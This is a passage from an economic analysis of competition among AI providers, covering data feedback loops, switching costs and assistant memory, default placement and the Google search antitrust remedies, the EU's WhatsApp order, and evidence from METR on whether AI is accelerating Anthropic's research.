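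The Mercatus argument is more convincing for the text that gives a model its general knowledge, since many sellers of such text don't compete with the buyer. A leader has little reason to sell records of live use, so Radsch's argument is more convincing there. But some of what a leader learns from its users could still reach its rivals through its models' output. Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2026) note in *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?* that AI-generated content makes up a growing share of the internet, so developers may train on the output of one another's models.

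### Which products have a strong loop?

Additional users probably do little to improve a model at general conversation. The largest developers already have enough ratings to measure common preferences accurately, and they can pay experts to judge unusual answers. User data matters even less for mathematics and self-contained programming problems, because a computer can check the answers.

Code completion produces fast, clear corrections, but Tencent's results suggest that a product with a few hundred regular users could collect enough corrections to improve substantially. A company with a new product has to attract those users with a model it built or borrowed. After that, a rival's larger user base may matter less than how well each company selects its data.

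Agents that do long jobs inside companies are the best candidate for a strong loop between usage and model quality. An insurer, for example, may not know for weeks whether an agent handled a claim correctly. Public text rarely records such decisions in detail, and nobody can write down rules for simulating every dispute. The developer with the most agents at work will see more of the unusual cases. If the agents also learn how each insurer operates, they combine learning across customers with learning about each customer, and in Hagiu and Wright's model that combination creates a network effect.

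Such a loop could still leave room for several developers. Experience with insurance claims may not much help an agent that schedules factory repairs, so different companies could lead in different trades, as in Sutton's market for flowmeters. An insurer that keeps its own records of its agents' work could also let a second developer train on them, unless its contract with the first forbids this.

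## What keeps customers with the AI provider they already have?

An AI provider can keep customers even after a rival matches its model. Switching may take time or money, or the product may be more useful because other people use it too. This second reason, called a network effect, has been weak for chatbots. Korinek and Vipra point out that a ChatGPT user gains little directly when someone else joins.

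### Could network effects become stronger?

Since Korinek and Vipra wrote in 2024, some AI products have added shared workspaces, where colleagues and an assistant work on the same files. Each colleague who joins makes the workspace more useful to the others, but this network effect doesn't extend beyond the team. A shared workspace therefore makes it harder for one person to switch providers without the rest of the team, but it does little to help the market leader win other teams.

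Apps that run inside an assistant could create an indirect network effect. Developers had made more than 100,000 custom versions of ChatGPT by 2024, which Korinek and Vipra saw as a possible first step toward making it a platform. Suppose an app earns $1 a year for every thousand users of the assistant it runs in. It would earn $200,000 a year on an assistant with 200 million users and $20,000 on one with 20 million. If each version of the app costs $50,000 a year, the developer supports only the larger assistant, whose wider choice of apps attracts more users. If a common standard cuts the cost of the second version to $5,000, the developer supports both. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting assistants to outside tools and data, can lower costs in this way.

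Agents that negotiate with one another could create a much stronger effect. If a traveler's agent could negotiate only with hotels that used the same provider's agents, travelers and hotels would both want the most popular provider. Telephone companies avoid this problem by connecting calls between their networks, and AI providers could avoid it by letting their agents communicate through a shared protocol. The leader would have the least reason to agree, because incompatibility harms a small network more than a large one.

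For now, switching costs probably do more than network effects to keep customers in place.

### Low prices first, higher prices later

Klemperer's theory of switching costs, which Farrell and Klemperer develop further, predicts that providers will offer new customers bargains, then raise prices once leaving is costly. Suppose two equally good providers each spend $200 a year to serve a customer, and switching costs the customer $60 in lost time. In the second year, the current provider can charge up to $260, because switching to a rival that charges $200 would also cost the customer $260, including the lost time. Both providers foresee this $60 profit, so in the first year they compete for the customer by cutting the price to as little as $140. If the providers value next year's money as much as this year's, the customer pays $400 over the two years, the same as without switching costs.

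Switching costs therefore don't always make customers worse off overall. But a challenger has to finance a loss of $60 on every new customer, and customers who don't expect the later price may choose badly.

Many providers charge everyone the same published price, so they cannot offer a discount only to new customers. Suppose a provider has 8 million existing customers, 2 million new ones are choosing, and its rival charges $200, which is also what it costs to serve each customer. If the provider charges $260, it earns $480 million from its existing customers but wins no new ones. If it charges just under $200, it earns nothing this year but wins all the new customers, who will bring in $120 million next year, so the high price is more profitable. With 2 million existing customers and 8 million new ones, the low price is more profitable, because it earns $480 million and the high price earns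 $120 million. Prices should therefore stay low while a market is growing fast and rise when growth slows.

### Do AI prices follow this pattern?

The near-cost prices of 2024 and OpenAI's operating losses fit the theory. Fierce competition or the pursuit of user data could also explain them.

There is less evidence of the later price rises. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) examines prices and use on OpenRouter and Microsoft's Azure cloud, where customers pay by the token for access through an API, an interface that lets their own software send requests to a model. Most closed models kept their launch price for as long as they were on sale, and new versions often cost about the same as the ones they replaced. Weighted by use, closed models changed price in 0.9% of weekly observations, compared with 10.5% for open-weight models. *Substitution Across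 LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026) also reports that prices of individual models barely moved between August 2025 and February 2026.

A constant price can become a bad deal as equally capable models get cheaper. Demirer and colleagues calculate that the lowest price for a model as capable as GPT-4 fell about a thousandfold in two years. A company that kept paying $10 for a job on an old model could eventually have bought similar quality for a cent. A provider can therefore profit from inattentive customers without raising its price. Li, He and colleagues (2026) found in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* that customers kept using older versions of open-weight models after newer ones came out.

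Advertisements can act like a price rise for consumers who pay nothing. OpenAI began testing them in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026 and extended them to 31 European countries in August, according to The AI Downside's *ChatGPT Ads Arrive in Europe, Starting With the Free Tier* (2026). Users of the free and Go plans see the advertisements unless they move to a more expensive subscription. This fits Klemperer's theory, but a company with heavy losses might sell advertising even if its users could easily leave. A better test would be whether users with years of stored conversations tolerate more advertising than new users do.

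### People whose assistants remember them

An assistant that remembers a user's work, family and preferences needs less explanation each time. Hagiu and Wright point out in *Is knowledge power?* that this makes existing customers less likely to leave but gives the company no advantage in competing for new ones. Brcic (2025), in *The Memory Wars*, considers memory the strongest form of lock-in yet created and argues that its value to the user grows faster than its depth. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) adds that leaving becomes psychologically harder for people who have confided in an assistant.

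Both arguments are theoretical. Brcic suggests measuring how long people take to work as well on a new platform as on their old one, and whether they stay longer when their assistant has a memory. Until then, there is reason to doubt that the value of that memory keeps accelerating. An assistant can learn a person's job, allergies and preferred tone within weeks, and later details, such as a fact about last year's holiday, add little. Long personal projects are an exception because every month adds decisions that the user would have to explain again to a new assistant.

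How much a person loses by switching AI assistants depends on whether the new one can import their past conversations and the memory, or profile, that the old assistant built from them. According to Tech and Social Cohesion's *How to Divorce Your Chatbot* (2026), most major chatbots let people download their conversations. Google and Meta accept chat files from other services, and Claude accepts a summary of what another assistant remembers. Google's *ICYMI* (November 2026) advertises that Gemini can import both chat files and summaries.

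The memory itself is harder to move. ChatGPT users on the free, Plus and Pro plans can export their data, according to OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data*. But *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) notes that, as far as its authors know, the export leaves out memory entries. *Memory Canonicalization* (2026) explains that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude share no memory format. MCP doesn't solve this, because it standardizes how systems exchange memories but not how they represent the contents. European data protection law provides for direct transfers between companies, but few AI companies offer them, according to *A turning point for AI portability* (2026) by the Data Transfer Initiative, which promotes tools for moving personal data.

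Better tools would also limit prices. In the earlier example, if a tool cut the cost of leaving from $60 to $20, a provider could charge at most $20 above its own cost, instead of $60.

Many enthusiasts already use several assistants. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026) surveyed AI users in late 2025. Of the 170 who gave complete answers on this point, 82% had used at least two assistants in the previous six months and 53% at least three. These figures don't establish Awan and colleagues' conclusion that switching costs are negligible, because trying a second assistant is easy, while making it the main one may mean giving up years of context. The sample also leaned toward enthusiasts, since recruitment was mainly through technology forums and professional networks, and about 80% of respondents used AI daily or almost daily.

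Habit may help keep customers with their provider. In the same survey, people who had started with ChatGPT rated it 1.34 points higher, on a five-point scale, than ChatGPT users who had switched from a competitor. Familiarity may explain the difference, but people who have already left one assistant may be harder to please. Korinek and Vipra add that flat subscription fees discourage people from paying for two services. Someone who splits the same work between two $20 subscriptions pays $40 instead of $20.

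Most consumers can probably switch providers today without much difficulty. Egan and colleagues found in card data that consumers are sensitive to price, which also suggests this. The most likely exceptions are people who have used one assistant for years for personal matters or long projects.

### Software teams

A software team can often change models by editing a few lines of code, especially if it uses an aggregator such as OpenRouter. Most of the work is repeating tests and adjusting prompts afterward. A prompt that makes one model return a clean table may make another add extra text that breaks the program. Agents need more checking, because small differences in how models use tools can cause failures many steps later.

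Suppose switching to a new model costs $10,000 and the new model is 30% cheaper to use. A team that spends $5,000 a month on AI saves $1,500 a month and needs nearly seven months to recover the cost. By then, a better model may be available. A team that spends $100,000 a month recovers the cost in ten days, so heavy users should switch more readily. Coding agents that can do some of the testing should make switching cheaper for everyone.

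An agent's memory may not work properly with a new model. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026) describes experiments in which the outcome depended on how the agent stored its memory. A knowledge graph, which records facts as links between named things, carried over well. A system that searched for memories by converting text into numbers had a 40% miss rate when it switched from one conversion method to another. Keeping the full original history allowed recovery when migrating in one direction but not the other.

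A customer who switches providers while an agent is in the middle of a job also has to transfer the agent's history. In *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services*, Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) deleted single early observations from artificial records of agents' work, and the success rate fell from 100% to 1% or less. The new provider has to process the history from scratch, while the old one has a cache, a stored copy of earlier computation that makes repeated text cheaper to process. With a small model on a laptop, processing about 65,000 tokens without a cache cost 237 times as much as with one.

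Switching costs less than that ratio implies, because the new provider can cache the customer's history after the first request. If a provider charged $3 per million tokens without a cache and 30 cents with one, moving a history of 100,000 tokens would cost an extra 27 cents.

Developers on OpenRouter move to new models quickly. Demirer and colleagues report that the ten most used models in December 2025 had about 60% of all use, up from about 30% in September, and that none of them had existed in February. Some growth is guaranteed because the models were selected by their December use, but it is still remarkable that the entire top ten was replaced in ten months. The leading companies changed too. Anthropic's share peaked at 50% in early 2025, Google's exceeded 40% by the middle of the year, and xAI took share from both after releasing a coding model in August.

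Much of the switching was between models from the same company. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell almost as much as use of the new model rose, while use of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash was barely affected. Counting changes of model therefore overstates how often customers change providers.

Providers can also lose market share without losing customers. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites a study in which closed models processed about 80% of OpenRouter's tokens between May and September 2025. By July 2026, closed models from the four leading American developers had 23%, although their total use was still rising. The two figures cover different groups of models, and neither shows how many customers left. If a group of providers grew from 80 units of usage to 115 while the market grew from 100 to 500, its share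 would fall from 80% to 23% even if it kept every customer.

Developers are probably the easiest customers for a rival to win, especially when they start new projects or have large AI bills. They are likely to be slower to switch providers for existing software with a small AI bill. OpenRouter's data may understate how slowly developers switch, because the service attracts those who want to switch easily.

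### Large organizations

At a bank or hospital, security staff have to approve a new AI provider, lawyers have to agree on how it may use confidential data, and engineers have to connect it to internal systems. Public agencies often have to follow purchasing rules as well. Brcic compares AI to customer relationship management software, which many companies hesitate to replace because they would have to move data and retrain staff.

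Long contracts can also protect a provider that falls behind for a while, which is valuable in a market where the best model may keep its lead for only a few months. Suppose a provider's customers sign three-year contracts that expire evenly over time. If its model is inferior for six months, only a sixth of the contracts expire before it catches up, so it can lose at most a sixth of these customers.

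The Azure data come from individual firms' accounts, probably including those of many established companies. Demirer and colleagues found that the share of firms using more than one model in a given month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to nearly 50% in mid-2025. But most of the firms that used several models sent more than 90% of their work to one, which they interpret as experimentation. Nearly all the widely used models on Azure at the time came from OpenAI, so many of these firms may have been comparing one OpenAI model with another.

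Cloud companies can make it easier to change models. Amazon and Google offer Anthropic's models, and Microsoft began offering them after the period covered by the Azure data. A bank that has already approved Microsoft's cloud can try Claude there without adding a cloud supplier, although it still has to test the model. This makes it easier for the bank to leave OpenAI but gives it more reason to stay with Microsoft, because its data, security settings and bills all remain on Azure.

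Large organizations probably face the highest switching costs of the three groups, though there is little direct evidence. Anthropic was still able to overtake OpenAI in revenue, mostly through sales to businesses, because so much business spending on AI was new. As growth slows, a larger share of sales will be renewals, and existing contracts will protect the providers that hold them.

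## How much do default settings and existing platforms decide who wins?

Google, Apple, Microsoft and Meta supply the phones, browsers, office programs and messaging services that most people use. They can offer those people an AI assistant without persuading them to switch from another company. In web search, a similar advantage helped Google hold between 80% and 90% of the US market for more than a decade. But OpenAI had no such platform when ChatGPT became the most popular AI assistant.

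### How a platform wins users for an assistant

The simplest way to use an existing platform to gain users is preinstallation. If a developer has to spend $20 on advertising for each person who downloads its app, a phone maker that ships its own assistant on every phone avoids that expense.

A default setting determines which service responds when someone types in a browser's address bar or holds down a button. Other companies can pay for that position, but the company that already earns the most from each user is likely to bid the most. A search company that makes $30 a year from each user can outbid a newcomer that makes $10, even if people would like the newcomer just as much.

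Bundling makes a rival compete with a product that seems free. For example, two assistants might each cost $6 a month to run. An employer gets $10 of value a month from the one that comes with its office software and $14 from the rival's. The rival has to charge at least $6, so the employer would gain at most $8 by buying its assistant, and it stays with the bundled one, which gives it $10 of value at no apparent charge. If the software company charged $6 for its assistant separately, the employer would gain only $4 from it and would choose the rival's.

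The owner of an operating system can also reserve some functions for its own assistant, such as responding to a spoken phrase or reading what is on the screen. A rival's app is then less useful even if its model is just as good.

Purchases on cloud marketplaces, where cloud companies sell other firms' software, can count toward the amount a customer has already promised to spend on the cloud. A bank that has promised to spend $10 million but needs only $9 million of computing can buy $1 million of AI there at no extra cost. Buying the same AI directly from its developer would cost the bank another $1 million. This favors the cloud company's own models and any others it agrees to sell. Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face could give the chip company a similar role in open-weight models.

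### The search case against Google

The US Department of Justice sued Google in 2020 over its contracts for default placement, and in August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), which set the remedies, restates his main findings. For more than a decade, Google had paid browser developers, phone makers and wireless carriers to make its search engine the default. Half of all US searches went through defaults covered by these contracts. Another 20% went to Google through Chrome browsers that users had downloaded themselves.

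Mehta found that the contracts sustained a feedback loop in which defaults brought Google more searches, data from those searches improved its results, and advertising revenue helped pay for the next default contracts. Rivals could not collect enough searches to compete. Neeva, a search engine built on AI, left the market because it could not get enough distribution.

The government asked Mehta to make Google sell Chrome and stop paying for placement. He refused both requests. Google had not used Chrome to impose the illegal restrictions, he reasoned, and some of its partners might not survive without the payments. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025), issued that December, has three main parts:

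- Google may still pay to be the default, but each agreement must end within a year and cannot stop a partner from offering rival products.
- Google must give qualified competitors a list of the web pages in its index and some of the user data behind its ranking systems, at marginal cost.
- Google must also supply them with search results for five years. In the first year these can cover up to 40% of a competitor's US searches, and the limit then falls.

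No witness in the first trial described AI as a near-term threat to search engines, but the first witness in the second trial did. Mehta wanted to keep Google from extending its dominance into AI, so the remedies also cover its Gemini assistant. Google cannot require phone makers to install Gemini to get the Google Play app store, or pay them to keep rival assistants off their phones. Apple can choose another company's assistant for Siri without losing Google's payments for search in Safari. AI developers can also qualify for the data and search results if they plan to compete with Google's search business. This matters to OpenAI because Google once refused its request for search results to support ChatGPT's answers.

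Vaheesan (2026), in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, argues that the courts have let Google keep the tools it uses against competitors. Vaheesan works at the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group that filed briefs supporting the government. In September 2026, another judge in a separate case about advertising technology also declined to break Google up.

Both sides have appealed the search ruling. Antitrust enforcers want to end Google's revenue sharing with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). State governments argue that Google will otherwise be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct," in a filing quoted in Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*. Google says it won on merit and wants the appeals court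 to throw out the monopoly finding itself, according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). The Justice Department and Google have jointly asked for a hearing as soon as December 9, 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. Mehta says he is prepared to revisit a payment ban if his other remedies do not restore competition, in a passage quoted in Cloudwards' *Google Avoids Harshest Measures In Landmark Antitrust Case*.

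### What happened when people tried Bing

Whether a payment ban would help depends on why defaults work. People may stay with Google because switching is a nuisance, because they never think about it, or because they prefer it. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, designed a field experiment to separate these explanations. In spring 2024 they recruited American computer users through a survey website and had them install a browser extension that recorded which search engine they used. The final sample was 1,461 people, 96% of whom mainly used Google. Allcott and colleagues randomly divided the Google users into four groups:

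- A control group received only instructions about bookmarks.
- A second group had to choose a default search engine and got help setting it.
- A third group was offered $10 to make Bing the default for two days. Nobody then reminded them to change back.
- A fourth group was offered $1, $10 or $25 to use Bing for two weeks, and then had to choose a default.

When participants who started with Google were asked to choose a search engine, Bing's share of their searches rose only from 0.7% to 1.9%, so the effort of switching was not what kept them with Google. Among the few who started with Bing, Google's share rose from about 4% to 18% after the same question.

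Trying Bing had a much larger effect. An offer of $1 gave Bing 31% of searches during the two paid weeks, which suggests that many people hardly minded which engine they used. An offer of $25 gave it 74%. Two months after the experiment began, Bing still had 22% of searches in the fourth group, although everyone in it could have gone back to Google. Of those who chose to stay and answered a follow-up survey, 66% said Bing was better than they had expected.

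Changing the default for two days had an even more lasting effect. Bing had 73% of that group's searches during the two days and about 40% from the fourth week onward. Of those still using Bing, 38% said they preferred it, while 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or found it too much effort.

A default keeps users who aren't paying attention and stops others from discovering that they like the alternative. Allcott and colleagues estimate that 34% of users never reconsider their default and that about 18% of Chrome users would prefer Bing once they knew it. If Chrome came with Bing as the default, Bing would keep the inattentive 34% and 18% of the other 66%, or about 46% of Chrome users, compared with about 1% now.

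Allcott and colleagues used these estimates to simulate several policies in the US desktop market, counting only Google and Bing.

| Policy | Google's share | Change in value to each user, per year |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 88.9% | – |
| Chrome users must choose an engine | 87.6% | +$0.07 |
| Bing is the default in every browser | 50.1% | −$72.93 |
| Bing is the default for two weeks, then users choose | 74.1% | +$0.06 |
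| Google shares its search data with Bing | 88.9% | +$0.01 |

A permanent Bing default would hurt users because many inattentive people strongly prefer Google. A two-week default would avoid most of that harm.

Data sharing has so little effect for two reasons. First, Bing's records suggest that access to Google's data would raise the share of searches in which people click the top result only from 23.5% to 24.8%. Second, people respond weakly to quality. When Allcott and colleagues secretly reversed the order of Bing's results for some participants, Bing's share fell by 3.4 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance.

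Mehta's refusal to order choice screens fits this evidence. His decision to order data sharing while letting Google keep buying defaults fits it less well. But the data-sharing estimate is the most speculative part of the study, and it concerns Bing, which already has an index of the web. An AI developer building its first search engine might gain more from shared data. The experiment also excluded phones, where switching may be harder.

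### Why ChatGPT won without a platform

According to evidence before the US District Court for the District of Columbia, OpenAI calculated in December 2024 that it had about 85% of the US market for AI assistants. Gemini had 7% and Claude 3%. Apple began connecting its devices to ChatGPT only that month, so that deal cannot explain OpenAI's lead. Copilot and Perplexity, an AI search company, shared the remaining 5%, even though Microsoft had built Copilot into its Edge browser and used some of OpenAI's own models for it. Google estimated in March 2025 that ChatGPT received 1.2 billion queries a day and the Gemini app 140 million. These figures are old for a fast-moving market, but the card data from April 2026 show a similar pattern among paying consumers.

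One explanation, suggested by the search experiment, is that ChatGPT was the first assistant many people tried, so they knew how good it was and had only a vague idea of the others. Putting a rival's icon on their phone did not change that, just as asking Google users to choose a search engine did not make them try Bing.

Placement has worked better where people did not have to form a new habit. Meta offers its assistant mainly inside Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, and Google estimated that it received more than 200 million queries a day, second to ChatGPT. Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear with its search results, reached 1.5 billion people. Google's US searches have grown by 1.5% to 2% since it introduced the summaries. Counts of Gemini app users leave out the people who read these summaries, although they get answers from Google's AI without choosing an assistant.

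Those early consumer figures are also not enough to judge how much defaults help Copilot in Microsoft 365, because employers buy that version and staff use it in Word, Outlook and Teams. The economics of bundling apply there if Copilot comes with the software. An employee who wants a summary of an email thread may also accept a slightly worse one to avoid copying the thread into another program.

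Defaults may also matter more as assistants become more alike. In the experiment, $1 was enough to get many people to switch search engines because they cared little which one they used. If people come to see Gemini, Copilot and ChatGPT as equally good, they will have little reason to replace whichever one came with their phone.

Apple has a valuable platform but no leading model. In January 2026 Apple and Google jointly announced that Apple would build its next models, including those for a new Siri, on Gemini. Unlike a search default, this arrangement does not get users used to Google's product, because people who talk to Siri are using an Apple product and may never learn that a Google model is behind it. Apple could later switch to another developer's model without asking its customers to do anything. Google has gained an important buyer, but Apple still controls access to the users.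 Under the search judgment, Google can pay to make Gemini the default in Siri only through one-year agreements. It is less clear that this limit applies when Apple buys a model to use under its own name.

### When the platform's owner can say no

ChatGPT could reach users through a website, but other products need a platform owner's permission. Perplexity persuaded Motorola to preload its app on new phones, but under the deal the app was kept off the home screen and users could not call it up by voice.

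The main dispute of this kind was over WhatsApp. Meta changed its terms for business customers in a way that shut out every AI assistant except its own. When European regulators objected, Meta offered to let rivals back in for a fee. Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition chief, called the fee "not economically sustainable for competitors" (Chan, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*, 2026). On June 9, 2026, the European Commission ordered Meta to give rivals free access within five working days (The Straits Times, *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI chatbots for free*, 2026). The order lasts until the investigation ends or until June 2029, whichever comes first. Meta could be fined up to 10% of its annual revenue if it disobeys.

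Meta said it would appeal. It complains that OpenAI and other very large companies will get a service for free that ordinary European businesses pay for. It also argued that rivals did not need WhatsApp and that their assistants strained its systems. The Commission rejected both arguments, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*. ChatGPT's success supports Meta's claim that rivals did not need WhatsApp, at least for OpenAI. A small developer that had built its whole service on WhatsApp would have been in a much weaker position.

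The Commission used a temporary order because its earlier cases against technology companies had taken years. Stucke and Ezrachi, in *Antitrust & AI supply chains*, argue that it is far easier to keep a market contestable than to make it contestable again. The search case supports them, since the parties are still arguing about the remedy six years after the Justice Department sued. In the WhatsApp case, regulators acted within about a year of starting to examine Meta's terms. The risk of acting so early is that the Commission may still decide that Meta broke no law.

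Permission matters even more for personal agents, which carry out everyday tasks for their users. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, Microsoft and xAI have all released one for consumers since mid-2026. *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent* (Colville, 2026) sets out the Open Markets Institute's case that companies with existing platforms could dominate this market. An agent that arranges a dinner may have to check a calendar, email the guests, find a restaurant and pay a deposit, and Google owns widely used products for each step. Colville lists 29 Google products around Google's assistant and 18 Microsoft products around Microsoft's. Many of them share data with the assistant or steer people toward it.

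Colville argues that if one or two agents handled most people's shopping, travel and news, their owners could charge merchants high commissions, favor advertisers and influence what people learn about politics. Colville accepts that these risks are lower if people can easily change agents, but the context that an agent stores about its user would make changing harder.

ChatGPT's history is a reason to doubt this forecast. Two of the six companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, have no phone, browser or email service of comparable reach, yet they launched agents at about the same time as the others. A rival agent can also work through ordinary websites, or connect to someone's Gmail account if both the user and Google allow it. But an agent depends on access to other companies' services far more than a chatbot does. If Google or Meta withdrew that access, a rival with a better model could still answer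 questions about the dinner but might be unable to invite anyone.

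## Could AI that speeds up AI research make a lead permanent?

A developer can use its best model in its own research before anyone else has access to it. Each better model helps the developer build the next one faster, a cycle that Korinek and Vipra call an intelligence feedback loop. The loop does not depend on users, partners or default settings, so a developer could pull ahead before its customers noticed any change. When Korinek and Vipra described it in 2024, they had little evidence beyond Google's announcement that AI was writing over a quarter of the company's new code. There is now much more, most of it about Anthropic.

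### When progress accelerates

Korinek and Vipra attach a condition. The leader can keep pulling away only as long as further progress does not become harder too quickly. A simple growth equation makes this precise:

growth rate of C = k × C^p / C^h = k × C^(p − h)

- C is the capability of the developer's best internal model.
- p measures how much better models help research. Doubling C makes research 2^p times as fast.
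- h measures how quickly discoveries get harder. Doubling C means that each further 1% gain takes 2^h times as much work.
- k stands for everything else, such as staff and computing capacity, and stays fixed here.

If p is 1 and h is 0.5, each doubling of capability raises the growth rate by 41%. If h is 1.5 instead, each doubling cuts the growth rate by 29%, so progress slows even though AI keeps getting better at research.

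If a leader is 40% more capable than a follower and each uses only its own models, the leader's capability grows 18% faster than the follower's when h is 0.5, so its lead widens. When h is 1.5, the leader's capability grows 15% more slowly and the lead shrinks. The loop gain is therefore above 1 when p is greater than h.

The lag in time, by contrast, stays constant if both developers have the same k. The follower's capability grows along the same curve from a later start, so it reaches each level the same amount of time after the leader, whether progress is speeding up or slowing down.

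### What a six-month lag is worth

A constant time lag can still become a large gap in power. If capability doubles every T months, a leader six months ahead is 2^(6/T) times as capable as the follower.

| Capability doubles every | Leader's advantage with a six-month lag |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.4 times |
| 6 months | 2 times |
| 2 months | 8 times |

The meaning of an eightfold advantage depends on the scale. One common scale is effective compute, which *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) defines as training compute multiplied by the gains from better methods. OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2025. At that pace, a follower relying on extra compute alone would need 18 months to increase its effective compute eightfold.

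Even a large gap in capability need not last. If the leader's capability doubled every two months for a year, it would finish 64 times as capable as it started. If progress then stopped at that level, a follower six months behind on the same path would catch up six months later. To make its lead permanent, the leader would have to use those six months to secure something the follower couldn't get afterward, such as most of the new supply of chips or long contracts with the largest customers.

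### Why a developer might keep its best model to itself

Selling a model also helps rivals with their research. Suppose a leader's old model, which anyone can buy, doubles the speed of research, and its new one triples it. If the leader sells the new model on terms that let rivals use it for research, their research can also go three times as fast. If the leader keeps the new model to itself, it makes 50% more progress than an otherwise equal rival using the old one. Selling the new model would also let rivals train their own models on its outputs.

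A leader that delays releasing a model gives up revenue it needs to pay for compute. But the more the model adds to research, the more the developer gains by withholding it. A developer that delays a release for safety reasons gets the same advantage unless it also limits its own use of the model, as Anthropic plans to do for 14 days with each new frontier model. Korinek and Vipra suggest that policy could weaken the feedback loop by giving outsiders quick access to the leading companies' most intelligent tools.

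Developers have internal models that are better than the ones they sell, but outsiders know little about how much better. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report refers to two such models, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*. Counting recent internal models also raises the estimated speed-up in Anthropic's progress from about 1.7 times to about 1.9, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Those models make it hard to argue that Anthropic made one jump, with a model called Mythos, and otherwise kept to its old pace, as someone could if they looked only at its released models.

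The same model may also be more useful inside the company, because developers can run many more copies of it, for longer, than most customers can afford. A comparison of released models can therefore fail to show a growing lead while the leader keeps its best work private.

### Can AI do the research itself?

Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars of compute. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the researchers who wrote the papers graded the results and rejected both. Two papers are a small sample, but *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* points out that most other tests use narrow tasks whose success is easy to verify, whereas much of a researcher's work is deciding what is worth trying.

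Kirgis and colleagues tested whether agents could replace researchers. A developer can gain a lead well before agents can do that if AI helps its existing researchers work faster.

### How much faster is Anthropic?

The best evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI research comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that a small METR team spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining Anthropic's data on released and unreleased models, training compute and staffing, and interviewing about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. Growth in training compute could not explain the change, and the team tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

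The doubling is uncertain. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other developers' models. That figure may be lower because part of Anthropic's improvement was catching up with competitors.

Readers also cannot check much of the strongest evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, to protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. The redactions do show that Anthropic considers its research methods valuable to rivals, which would make little sense if rivals already knew the methods or could not use them.

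Anthropic's own figures are close to METR's. In August the company publicly described the speed-up from AI as large but less than a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's private central estimate was just below two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling plausibly caused by AI. The company says in its stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models of mid-July had crossed the company's early warning threshold.

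FutureSearch notes that Google's documentation for Gemini 4 Argon lists the company's thresholds for AI-driven research as not reached. Anthropic and Google define their thresholds separately, so this does not show that Anthropic's feedback loop from AI-driven research is stronger than Google's.

Employees' estimates are much higher. Anthropic staff informally report that internal models make them about 12 times as productive. Cotra explains how this could be consistent with a mere doubling of overall progress:

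1. Capability depends on both compute and methods. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve about two to three times as fast to double the overall pace.
2. Finding better methods takes both labor and experiments. If the two matter equally, progress depends on the square root of each, so the amount of effective labor must rise four to nine times.
3. Researchers make the easiest discoveries first. After months of fast progress, they need more help to keep up the pace, perhaps ten times the original labor.

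The second step is sensitive to how much labor is assumed to count. For methods to be improving 2.5 times as fast, effective labor must have grown by a factor of 6.25 if labor counts for half, or 3.7 if it counts for 70%.

There are also reasons to distrust the figure of 12. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and gave little weight to the report's staff survey because of the small sample, the wording, and the difficulty people have judging such effects. Thomas Kwa, also of METR, considers what happens if work other than coding is a strict bottleneck. In that case, a researcher who spends half the day coding and the other half planning experiments would get 1.8 times as much done if coding became ten times faster, and only twice as much if it became instantaneous. Epoch AI has listed more than sixty tasks involved in AI research, and any that AI does badly could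 become the bottleneck.

AI has very probably sped up Anthropic's research. The evidence that it has doubled the speed is weaker, and the evidence for a twelvefold gain in labor is weaker still. A gain that large would require AI to help with both engineering and choosing research directions.

### A forecast for 2027

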